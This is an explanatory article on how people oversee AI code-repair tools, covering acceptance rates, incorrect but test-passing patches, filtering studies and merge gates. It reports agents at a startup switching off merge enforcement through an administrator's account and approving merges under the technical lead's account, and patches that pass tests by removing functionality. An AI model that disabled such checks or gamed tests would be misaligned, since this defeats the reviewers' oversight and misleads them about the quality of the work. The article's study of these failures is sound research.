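# Human oversight of AI code-repair tools: rules for accepting patches, developer feedback and changed roles

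## What is an AI code-repair tool, and where do people come in?

An AI code-repair tool takes evidence of a fault in a program, works out the cause and writes a patch, which is a change to the source code meant to remove the fault. Researchers have worked on repair tools since the early 2000s. Facebook brought two into its engineers' daily work at the end of the 2010s, and since 2025 companies have run tools built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most of these tools leave at least one decision to a person. Choosing which decisions to leave to people has become harder as the number of patches has grown.

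### One fault, from report to fix

Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders of 50 euros or more and charges 5 euros on anything smaller. A customer complains that her order came to exactly 50 and she still paid for delivery. The code behind the charge looks like this:

```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The developer or tool handling the complaint first has to reproduce the fault, or make it happen on demand. The usual way is to write a test, a few lines that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Here the test is `delivery_charge(50) == 0`, which currently fails. The next step is to find the cause. In this case it is one missing character, but in a codebase of millions of lines, finding the cause can take longer than fixing it. One common method is bisection, which means running the failing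 test on earlier versions of the code to find the change that introduced the fault.

The patch replaces `>` with `>=`. The developer runs the new test, which now passes, and then the regression tests, which are older tests of behaviour that should stay the same. The developer then submits the patch as a pull request, a proposed change that is checked before it joins the shared code. Meta's engineers call this a diff. Automated checks run and a second developer reads the change. If the checks pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the patch, or "lands" it, as Meta's engineers say. Customers receive it in the next release, and the team watches crash counts and complaints. If the patch causes trouble, the team can undo the merged change, which is called reverting it. An incident is a failure in the running software that needs an urgent response.

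*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which follows nearly the same route with a language model doing the middle part. A simple rule-based bot detects that a test has begun to fail, bisects to find the responsible change and assigns the failure to an owner. The agent then works in a loop. In each round, the model writes a short note on what to try next, issues one of 15 commands, such as reading a file, searching the code, editing or running the tests, and receives the output. The loop ends when the agent finishes or runs out of budget. Test results and warnings from static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) go back into the loop. On 123 past failures, that feedback raised the share the agent solved from 28.5% to 42.3%.

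A second language model then compares the patch with the kind of fix Meta's engineers accept, to filter out patches that make the test pass by improper means. An engineer, usually the person who broke or wrote the test, sees the patch only after this check. The engineer also gets a record of the agent's steps and the test results, and can accept, modify or reject the patch.

### Plausible and correct patches

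The shop's only test checks an order of exactly 50 euros. This patch passes it:

```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    return 0
```

The patch gives everyone free delivery. It is *plausible* because it passes the available tests, but it is not *correct*, because a correct patch removes the fault without breaking intended behaviour. A regression test that expects a charge of 5 on an order of 20 would expose the error. But a patch that changes the condition to `total > 49` passes both tests and still gives free delivery on an order of 49.50. Adding tests can rule out more wrong patches but not all of them, since any finite set of tests covers only some of the inputs a program will receive.

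Early repair tools deleted the awkward code most of the time. GenProg, the best known of them, generated many small edits and kept those that passed the tests, and its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch even produced the right outputs on the test inputs. Such patches could pass because some test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code. Of 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to removing functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects.

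Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but some plausible patches are still incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In one experiment, researchers took patches that had passed AI-generated tests and ran them against tests the repair system had not been given. 50 of 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. Newer models have overtaken both, so these rates are out of date, but a model that misreads the problem can still write the same misreading into both the patch and the test.

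A second study in their audit took 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past issues from open-source projects that AI developers use to score coding agents. Running all the projects' own tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. The researchers also ran generated inputs through each patched program and the original developers' fixed version, and 260 patches behaved differently on at least one input. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because neither the code nor the issue made clear which behaviour the program's owners had wanted.

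Stronger tests catch more faulty patches, but they can also reject valid ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added harder tests to the same 500 tasks and examined 100 patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases. In 53 of the tasks, however, some of the new tests required details specific to the original developer's fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. Tests that come with a project can have the same defect. According to OpenAI, this is because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, so a different but valid repair may fail.

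A project may also not want a patch that is correct. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and others ignored the project's standards. The result shows that passing tests is not enough to make a patch acceptable. It is weaker evidence of what current tools can do, because the agents had a single attempt with no feedback and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

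### Where a person can step in

Every organisation that uses a repair tool has an acceptance rule, written or unwritten, that sets which conditions must be met and who must agree before a patch is merged. A person can act at several points in this process.

The earliest decision is which faults to send to the tool. Meta's bot tries to screen out tests that fail only now and then, because those failures may not come from a fault in the code. A tool can also decline a fault it is unlikely to fix, which researchers call abstention. Both practices leave people with fewer bad patches to read.

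A person can also approve a plan before the tool writes any code. *AppLooper* (2026) describes HULA, an agent system inside a company's issue tracker, in which engineers refine the agent's plan and later review its code. The engineers found that it saved effort on some straightforward tasks, but they continued to raise concerns about code quality. A plan is quicker to read than a patch, and it lets people spot misunderstandings early. In the shop's case, a reader could easily tell a plan to "remove the delivery charge" from one to "include orders of exactly 50". However, a plan can't show whether the code carries it out.

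Developers also review the patch itself, which is what most people mean by human oversight of these tools. A developer overrides the tool by rejecting or rewriting its proposed patch, or by undoing it later. Developers can override an automated check's verdict in the same way.

Merging is another point of control, because hosting platforms such as GitHub can refuse to merge a pull request until it meets set conditions. At Bashi AI, a London startup, a pull request needed approval from an account other than its author's and a passing run of the required check. This kind of control works only if nobody subject to it can turn it off. In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji (2026), the startup's technical lead, reports that for a few days agents working through an administrator's account switched off enforcement around individual merges.

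The last step is the revert, which restores the old code but does not undo what happened in the meantime. The shop will not recover the delivery charges it failed to collect.

An organisation can have people at these points approve each patch, or have them supervise the process that approves patches. A supervising manager at the shop might require a person to read any patch that touches prices, but let corrections to the help pages merge once the tests pass. She would then read a sample of the merged patches, count the reverts and stop the tool if the count rose. She is responsible for the rule and for noticing when it fails, but she never sees most individual patches.

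*Loop Engineering* (2026) takes a similar position, concentrating human effort at a few consequential gates. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and would replace human inspection with agents, making review an automatic check that, like compilation, reports a result and passes or blocks the change. The case for approving each patch rests on those 51 undecided patches. When neither the tests nor the issue settles what the code should do, someone who knows has to be asked, and a rule made in advance may not identify when to ask.

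In practice, the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside. Once Bashi AI's gate was fully in force, all 263 merges into the main code (excluding a bot's routine dependency updates) had a valid approval on record. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. Some of those approvals passed on Manji's own decision and others he had left to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which. Anyone reading the log would have seen a person approving each patch, even though he was supervising a process for an unknown share of them.

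### From SapFix to language-model agents

In September 2018, Facebook, now Meta, announced SapFix, a tool that generated fixes for crashes found in its Android apps by Sapienz, the company's automated testing system. Facebook claimed that nobody had previously deployed a machine-generated fix, with end-to-end testing, on a codebase of that size (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes several strategies. SapFix handled frequent crashes by reverting all or part of the change that had introduced them. For more complex crashes, it tried templates drawn from engineers' past fixes, and if no template fitted, it made small changes to the crashing statement. It then checked that each candidate compiled, that the crash had gone and that no new crash had appeared, and sent the result to a reviewer. SapFix could not merge anything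 without that reviewer's acceptance. "Engineers are always in the loop," the company wrote. Trials had begun in August, and by the time of the announcement reviewers had accepted some patches for production, though Facebook did not say how many. Marginean, Bader and colleagues presented the system in *SapFix* at a software engineering conference in May 2019.

Figures are available for the first three months of Getafix, a companion tool to SapFix. According to Facebook's *Getafix* account, the tool supplied about half of the SapFix candidates that passed every test. Getafix learned from pairs of faulty code and human repairs, grouping similar edits into patterns ranging from general to specific. When Infer, Facebook's static analyser, raised a new warning, Getafix ranked the patterns that might apply. It showed the developer only the top suggestion, and only if a second run of Infer no longer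 raised the warning.

Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Getafix*, followed about 250 warnings about code that might use an object that does not exist. Developers accepted the suggested fix for 106 of them (42%) and wrote an equivalent fix themselves for another 9%. Getafix ran no tests, to save time. A typical fix makes a function stop early when the object is missing, which silences the warning but may skip work the program needed to do. Bader and colleagues acknowledged this risk and relied on the human reviewer to notice the problem.

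In 2022, researchers knew little about how well reviewers judged patches from repair tools. Winter, Nowack and colleagues (2022) reviewed 260 studies of automatic repair in *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* and found that only 17 included any study of people. Winter and colleagues expected repair tools to take over finding and fixing faults, leaving developers with new tasks such as writing specifications for the tools and verifying the patches.

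Language models widened the range of faults a tool could attempt. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, since updated) classifies 66 systems released between January 2022 and April 2026. Some rely on extra training for repair or on a carefully built prompt. Others run the model through a sequence of steps fixed by a designer. In agentic systems, the model chooses each next step itself. Meta's Engineering Agent is agentic, and during its first three months in production, engineers merged about a quarter of the patches it generated.

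### More patches than readers

SapFix dealt with Android crashes at one company, but coding agents now write patches, new features and tests, all of which need time from the same reviewers. The research group Epoch AI counted 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. A panel of AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor's merged output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Bashi AI, which has an engineering team of three, merged 344 pull requests in the last 2.7 weeks of the period Manji studied, or more than 120 a week.

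Anthropic, he notes, reports merging over 30,000 changes a day. If each took a person ten minutes to read, that would be 5,000 hours of reading daily, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people. A repair tool can produce ten candidate patches for little more than the price of one, but the cost of having someone who knows what the code is for review them does not fall in the same way. GitHub has responded by letting its AI reviewer, a model that reads a change and reports faults in it, submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. When asked for times their own reviewing had made a difference, the two engineers on Manji's team both described cases where they had tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing.

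## How often do developers accept AI patches, and what does acceptance show?

Published acceptance rates for AI-written changes range from about 25% to more than 80%. The rates depend partly on the tool, but also on which patches an organisation counts and whether someone discarded the weak ones first. A high rate does not prove that the patches were good, because developers may have rewritten patches before merging them or merged incorrect ones.

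### Meta's Engineering Agent

Maddila and colleagues studied Meta's tool on a benchmark of 123 past failures and then in daily use. Without feedback, the agent solved 28.5% of the benchmark failures. Static analysis alone raised this to 34.1%, test results alone to 43.9%, and the two together to 42.3%. Meta used both in production because adding static analysis cut the rate of errors during a run from 1.0% to 0.2%, while the agent solved only two fewer benchmark failures than with test results alone. Given five separate attempts at each failure, the agent solved 58.5% at least once, but Meta chose a single attempt to limit cost and delay.

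"Solved" here means only that the failing test now passes. Engineers applied a stricter standard when they labelled 244 of the agent's patches by hand to test the AI judge, and found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, so it would have saved engineers from reading 83 patches but lost 11 good ones. Because 77% of the patches were unacceptable, rejecting patches at random would have been right about 77% of the time, compared with 87% for the judge, a figure Maddila and colleagues stress. The judge let through 115 unacceptable patches and 46 acceptable ones, so the acceptable share of the patches left for engineers to review rose from 23% to 29%.

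Between February and April 2025, the agent sent engineers 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them, meaning that someone commented, approved or asked for changes, and merged 405. That is 25.5% of all the patches sent and 31.5% of those reviewed. The rate among reviewed patches is a better guide to whether a reviewer will accept a patch, while the rate among all patches better shows how much of the agent's output Meta uses.

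Neither figure counts the failures for which the agent produced no patch that passed its checks. If failures in production resembled those in the benchmark, the agent would get the test to pass for about 42 in every 100. If engineers merged a quarter of those patches, about 11 of the 100 failures would end in a merged fix, or fewer once the judge had removed some. Estimating how much repair work the tool saves engineers requires a figure of this kind, and this rough estimate is much lower than either published rate.

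Not all the unmerged patches were bad. Maddila and colleagues point out that engineers might have merged some of the 304 unreviewed patches if there had been more reviewers. In a sample of 100 engineers' comments, which later led Meta to change the tool, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only occasionally.

### Higher rates in open-source projects

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers searched GitHub for pull requests from roughly the first two months after Claude Code's release in February 2025, using the line that the agent adds to its descriptions. They compared 567 of these, from 157 projects, with an equal number that the same developers had written without the agent in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-written pull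 requests and 91.0% of the others.

Claude Code's users had already filtered its work, which probably explains part of the gap with Meta. Meta's agent sent out a patch automatically whenever the checks passed. A developer using Claude Code started the task, could look at the result and then decided whether to submit it. Abandoned attempts left no pull request for the researchers to find. The work was also different, as only 31% of a sample of the merged pull requests fixed bugs. Many of the others restructured code, updated documentation or added tests.

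Watanabe and colleagues also checked whether merged pull requests had been revised before merging, counting those with a single commit (one saved set of changes) as unrevised. By this measure, developers revised 45.1% of the merged agent-written pull requests and 41.5% of the merged human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If only unrevised pull requests count as accepted, the acceptance rate falls from 83.8% to 46% for Claude Code and from 91.0% to 53% for humans.

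Nearly half of the revised agent-written pull requests needed a bug fix. In one, the original code issued a warning when file operations failed, and the revision made the program stop instead so that it would not continue with damaged data. Claude was a named co-author of some of the later commits in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests, so people did not make all the revisions alone.

Microsoft's .NET team published a longer record in March 2026. .NET is the company's platform for building and running software, and its main repository holds more than 14 million lines of text. Over ten months, maintainers there asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging and still had 90 open at the end. Microsoft reports a success rate of 67.9%, which excludes the open pull requests. Counting those, 60.9% had been merged. For bug fixes, the success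 rate was 69.4%, again excluding open pull requests.

Microsoft's own engineers had a rate of 87.1% in the same repository. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people kept more of the complex work for themselves and gave the agent more limited tasks. The agent also got more help. People added at least one commit to 52.3% of its merged pull requests, while only 10.3% of merged pull requests written by people had commits from anyone besides the author.

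An agent's acceptance rate also partly reflects how well the organisation has set it up. When the team first switched the agent on, a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed to build the code, and nobody had written instructions for it. Maintainers merged 38.1% of the pull requests from that period and 69% of those after the first fixes to the setup. The early group is small, since the agent opened only 24 pull requests in the whole first month, and newer models arrived during the later period. Still, an agent that cannot compile its own code cannot check whether its patches work.

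### Why maintainers turn fixes down

Developers accept bug fixes less often in broader samples of open-source work. *An Empirical Study of Failed Agentic Pull Requests in GitHub* (2026) covers about 33,000 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers merged changes to documentation and build settings most often, and bug fixes and performance work less often. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) counted 3,225 bug fixes from Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor. Maintainers had closed 1,497 of them, or 46.4%, without merging.

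That figure leaves out OpenAI's Codex, because Abujadallah and colleagues could not tell how much Codex had contributed to each fix. The omission probably raises the rejection rate, since Codex had the highest average acceptance rate (83%) in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which covers all kinds of work. Copilot had the lowest, at 45%. Rankings vary between studies, however. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude ahead of Copilot, Cursor and Devin, and finds no significant difference between Claude and Codex.

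To find out why maintainers had rejected the fixes, Abujadallah and colleagues read the discussions and test results of 306 rejected pull requests. Their 14 reasons fall into a few groups:

| Reason for closing the pull request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49% |
| No longer relevant: inactive, replaced by another change or low priority | 76 | 25% |
| Wrong, incomplete or unsuitable fix | 31 | 10% |
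| The agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 | 8% |
| Failing builds or tests, or a change that broke other behaviour | 22 | 7% |

Only the third and last rows cover problems with the code itself, and together they account for about one rejection in six. An automatic rule closed most of the pull requests in the "no longer relevant" group after a period without activity. The real share of faulty patches could be much higher, because half the cases have no recorded reason and a maintainer may close an obviously bad patch without comment. The two people who labelled the cases also disagreed on 93 of the 306, and a third person settled those.

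Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections of Claude Code's pull requests came from circumstances in the project, such as a developer choosing another solution, rather than from flaws in the code. But they faced the same difficulty, because maintainers had closed 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests without explanation. Their conclusion therefore rests on the 33 that came with a reason.

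A developer may reject a patch even when it makes exactly the change requested. One .NET issue was a proposal that the software refuse certain odd search patterns it currently accepted. Copilot made the change cleanly and updated the tests that no longer passed. When the engineer read those tests, he saw that earlier developers had allowed the patterns on purpose, so he closed both the pull request and the issue. Microsoft's table counts the pull request as a failure, although the engineer estimated that the attempt had saved him several hours of investigation.

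### Why an accepted patch may still be wrong

Acceptance rates cover only the faults that people chose to hand over, which tend to be the easier ones. The .NET engineers looked for bugs with a clear description and a likely fix of manageable size. They were much more cautious with the parts of .NET written in C++, where the agent made more mistakes and could not test code meant for Windows. Microsoft calls its success rates for that area "deceptively high" because they come from a few carefully selected tasks. Maintainers also accepted small changes more often, merging 80% of the decided pull requests that changed one to ten lines and 64% of those that changed between 101 and 500.

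Meta's benchmark also has a selection effect, because it includes only failures that an engineer had already fixed by changing the program and not the tests. In production, the test itself sometimes needs correcting, and nobody knows in advance which failures are of that kind. An agent that changes a working program to satisfy an outdated test would produce a plausible patch that makes the software worse.

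Reviewers also disagree about what is good enough, so one maintainer might reject a patch that another would merge. METR found that maintainers accepted 68% of human patches that had already been merged, though this rate rests on only 47 patches from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. On average, the maintainers rated those patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches.

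METR divided each model's merge rate by the 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%, or half the rate for human work. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject. Across five models, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

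The tests seldom rejected valid patches. METR also showed maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a project would normally ask for, and this favoured the AI patches. Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers could not run any automated checks themselves and knew only that the patches had passed some tests.

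METR's maintainers read every patch they judged, but a pull request on GitHub can be merged without anyone reading it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an analysis in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Some developers will have read the code without recording a review, but a merge doesn't show which ones did.

A pull request counts as accepted even if a person wrote the part that makes it work. At .NET, maintainers merged 86.2% of the decided agent pull requests to which a person had added commits, and 55.1% of the rest. The edits may not have caused all of the difference, since engineers had little reason to repair a patch they already meant to discard. But the overall rate of 67.9% reflects the work of both the agent and the engineers, so an organisation that plans to merge patches without reading them cannot expect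 the same quality from the agent alone.

Developers find some faults only after merging a patch. A .NET engineer reported that a decoding function wrongly returned an error about too little space when its input contained blank characters. Copilot fixed the case he described, reviewers asked for more tests and the team merged the patch. The engineer later noticed other variations of the same problem, reopened the issue and submitted a second fix. The first patch, which was correct for the cases it covered, stayed in place.

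Counting reverts would miss that case, because nobody undid anything. Microsoft found reverts for 3 of the 535 merged agent pull requests and for 33 of 4,251 others. These shares are too small and too similar to tell apart. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes to merged pull requests from five agents in popular open-source projects. They searched the 30 days after each merge for a merged fix that touched at least one of the same files, and then people and a language model judged whether it repaired the earlier change. They found a possible follow-up fix for 22.9% of the agents' merges, but a confirmed one for only 4.5%.

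Over the same months, developers or agents had to fix 3.7% of the agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of those written by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison does not control for task difficulty, so some of the gap may come from the kind of work agents received. The pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and the agents have improved since.

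These percentages probably underestimate how many merged changes were faulty. They leave out faults that nobody noticed within a month, faults that developers fixed in a different file, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined this last problem by running a static analyser on the code before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and maintainers accepted. Most of the new warnings concerned poor structure, and a smaller number pointed to bugs, which were often severe. An analyser's warning is weaker evidence of a fault than a confirmed fix, since some warnings never cause trouble.

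Reviewers would have had trouble predicting which merges would need more work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared features visible at the time of merging and found almost no overall difference between the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix and those that did not. Only the number of commits stood out, and only within the same project, where a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

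## Which patches should a developer be shown?

The simplest policy, showing developers every patch the tool writes and letting them choose, works badly when most patches are wrong. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) ran Google's repair agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs reported by people, and only 11% of the attempts worked. An engineer who reviewed every attempt would have seen about eight failures for each success.

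Each failure also takes up reviewers' time, which is already short. When one company set out to double its developers' output, each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made during review, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

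Bad suggestions may also make developers less willing to read the good ones. Cambronero and colleagues give this as a reason for filtering, as do Williams, Callan and colleagues (2023) in *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*. The evidence is mostly indirect. One Bloomberg tool opened its own pull requests to remove old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Engineers accepted 5–8% of these pull requests in daily work. In controlled studies of repair tools, engineers who were already inclined to look at the patches accepted 42–50%. Bloomberg's engineers may have lost patience with the tool, or the changes may have had little to do with what they were working on.

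### A threshold for showing a patch

Whether a patch is worth showing depends on what a good one saves and what a bad one costs. Let *p* be the chance that the patch is correct, *v* the working time that a correct patch saves, and *r* the time needed to read any patch. The reader fails to notice a bad patch with probability *q*, and each one that slips through causes a loss *L*, also counted in working time. On average, showing the patch saves *pv*, costs *r* in reading time and loses another (1 − *p*)*qL* through missed faults. It is worth showing when

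*pv* − *r* − (1 − *p*)*qL* > 0

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*r* + *qL*) / (*v* + *qL*)

Suppose a correct patch saves two hours (*v* = 120 minutes) and reading a patch takes 15 minutes. The reader misses one bad patch in ten (*q* = 0.1), and each miss loses ten hours (*L* = 600). Then *qL* is 60, and the threshold is 75/180, or about 0.42. These inputs are illustrative, and a team would need to substitute its own.

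Most of that threshold comes from the bad patches that readers miss. If readers never missed one, *q* would be zero and the threshold would fall to 15/120, or 0.125, so a patch with a one-in-six chance of being right would still be worth showing. If a missed fault took up 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold would be 0.85. The manager of the online shop could therefore show her developers fairly doubtful patches for the help pages but only very promising ones for the code that sets prices.

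Cambronero and colleagues sketch a similar calculation in an appendix, but leave out the harm done when a reviewer accepts a bad patch. They define *v* as the value of fixing the bug plus the harm of leaving it open, which gives a threshold of *r*/*v*. This threshold is reasonable if reviewers catch nearly every bad patch, but too low if they don't.

The rule assumes that the reader never rejects a correct patch and that a developer who sees no patch fixes the bug in the usual way. It also leaves out two effects. Any loss of trust would make a bad patch more harmful and raise the threshold. But Williams and colleagues point out that a wrong patch can still be useful when it draws an engineer's attention to a real problem, which would lower the threshold.

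### Google's two filters

Nobody knows *p* for a new patch, so an organisation has to estimate it. Cambronero and colleagues tested two filters for this purpose. Abstention screens bugs before the agent starts work, and validation screens the patches afterwards.

The abstention filter uses only the bug report and can't search the code, so it needs little enough compute to run on every bug. A small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the report, a description of what the agent can do and five guidelines for assessing the report. These cover whether the report describes the problem clearly, points to the code at fault, suggests a small fix, explains how to reproduce the fault and contains everything the agent will need. The model must answer "success" or "failure", and the agent attempts the bug only if the model assigns "success" a probability of at least 0.5.

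Four of the researchers drew up the guidelines after reading 50 other bug reports. Adding the guidelines raised the success rate on the remaining bugs from 17% to 21%. Whether a report passes the filter seems to depend partly on how well it is written. Reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those that failed, and mentioned more names that looked like code. A complaint to the shop that "delivery is wrong" might not pass, even though the fault takes one character to fix.

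Validation has more to work with, because the patch now exists. It proceeds in five steps:

1. The system builds the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a test that reproduces it, the system runs that test instead. It discards any patch that fails.
2. It discards any attempt in which the agent's own last test run failed.
3. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the bug report and the original versions of the files that the patch changed. It writes a "fix specification", a list of properties that a correct fix should have. It does not see the patch at this stage.
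4. The model then receives the report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the patch fixes the bug, with an explanation.
5. A "no" scores zero. For a "yes", the system calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The organisation can show every patch with a "yes", or only those whose scores fall in the top quarter or the top tenth.

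The specification gives the model something to check the patch against. With a specification, the model approved 28% of the wrong patches. In a variant without one, where the model read the full record of the agent's attempt, it approved 64%.

A specification can be wrong too. One report was a request to change how an app displayed amounts of money when a customer used reward points. The agent changed the display whether or not the customer used points, and the model approved the patch because the specification had not limited the change to reward points. In another case, the agent guessed the wrong data field from existing test files, and the specification named the same wrong field.

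### What the filters gain and lose

On the 174 human-reported bugs, an attempt counted as a success if the patch passed a test that the agent had not seen. Cambronero and colleagues say that passing such a test matches correctness closely in Google's code. Abstention alone raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.21, and the strictest validation alone raised it to 0.29. Together, the two filters raised it to 0.35 with the top quarter of scores and to 0.53 with the top tenth.

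The table shows how the number of bugs changes. The last two columns give the number of bugs left multiplied by the success rate, assuming the developer receives one attempt per bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 0.11 | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention only | 39 | 0.21 | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention, then a "yes" verdict | 33 | 0.29 | 10 | 23 |
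| Abstention, then the top quarter of scores | 25 | 0.35 | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth of scores | 12 | 0.53 | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting spares the developer nearly all the failures, but it also loses most of the fixes. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts. The strictest setting leaves only 12 bugs, so it loses at least 35 of those 47. Most of this loss comes from abstention, which removes about 30 fixable bugs before the agent tries them. Validation also rejects many good patches. A patch that passed the hidden test had a 54% chance of surviving the yes-or-no verdict, 36% of reaching the top quarter and 16% of reaching the top tenth.

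Under the illustrative figures above, this loss is worth accepting. Only the 0.53 setting clears the threshold of 0.42, and each patch it shows saves about 20 minutes on average. At 0.35, each patch shown results in an average net loss of 12 minutes. But if reviewers caught every bad patch, the looser setting would be slightly better, saving about 11 hours over its 25 bugs, compared with about 10 hours over 12 bugs for the stricter one. An organisation therefore can't choose the right strictness without some idea of how often its reviewers miss bad patches.

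A team also can't apply the threshold directly to the model's scores, because they are not probabilities of being correct. The two wrongly approved patches described above scored 0.63 and 0.60, and a correct one scored 0.65. Cambronero and colleagues argue that a filter works as long as better candidates tend to get higher scores. That is enough to rank patches, but not to choose a cutoff. To choose one, the team could group its past patches by score, calculate the share in each group that proved correct, and show new patches only when their scores fall in a group whose share is above the threshold.

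Automated systems reported two other sets of bugs. One set, from Google, contained 198 null-pointer errors, in which a Java program tries to use an object that does not exist. The researchers did not use abstention on these bugs, because every report recorded where the program had failed and they assumed that all the bugs were suitable. Code owners or other engineers judged the patches. They accepted 38% of those that had passed the build and regression tests, and 62% of those in the top tenth of validation scores. Filtering by the yes-or-no verdict made little difference.

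Sanitizers, which watch a running program for problems such as memory errors, found the remaining 50 bugs. Each bug had a test that reproduced the fault, and half the patches that passed this test were correct. Strict validation raised that share to 62%, or 65% without the fix specification. Showing a developer four unfiltered patches gave a 74% chance that at least one was correct, but the developer would have to read all four. Validation did not help with data races, where two parts of a program use the same data at once and interfere with each other. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that many of these patches added a lock that stopped the interference but held up other parts of the program for too long.

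These results come from one company and from models that Google has since replaced. The human-reported bugs were also tidier than those in an ordinary backlog, because each had a known fix of fewer than 150 lines and a test to confirm it, and none relied on a screenshot.

### Bugs the tool should leave alone

Abstention misses many fixable bugs, but there is a good case for judging the bug before judging the attempt. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined 3,492 attempts by seven models at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They trained predictors to estimate, from an attempt in progress, whether it would fail. Given one failed and one successful attempt, the predictors picked out the failure about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the same issue picked out the failure 92% of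 the time.

Of the 994 failures, 448 (45%) involved 64 issues that none of the seven models solved. A filter that recognised those issues would have prevented these failures without losing a fix. However, nobody has 16 other models' results for a new bug. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) produced probabilities that agreed well with actual success rates, as the threshold rule requires, but it used features of the reference fix, which a new bug also lacks. Agents succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 17.7% of the tasks, so information about the bug can never predict the outcome in every case.

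Some bug reports need no patch because somebody has already fixed the fault. Google's abstention filter does not check for this and relies on earlier screening to do so. Leaving the decision to the agent is risky. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 issues with the correct fix already in place. The agents, running on five models from late 2025 and early 2026, changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a smaller test in which all four models did this on most runs.

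Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling an agent to reproduce the fault first helped only when they added that it could stop if there was nothing to fix. With that addition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%. But it also became too cautious. When an earlier patch had fixed the issue only partly or incorrectly, and the code still needed a repair, Sonnet made a change in 19% of cases, down from 29%. Where a test for the fault exists, such as the shop's `delivery_charge(50) == 0`, running it before calling the agent is a safer way to check whether the fault is still there.

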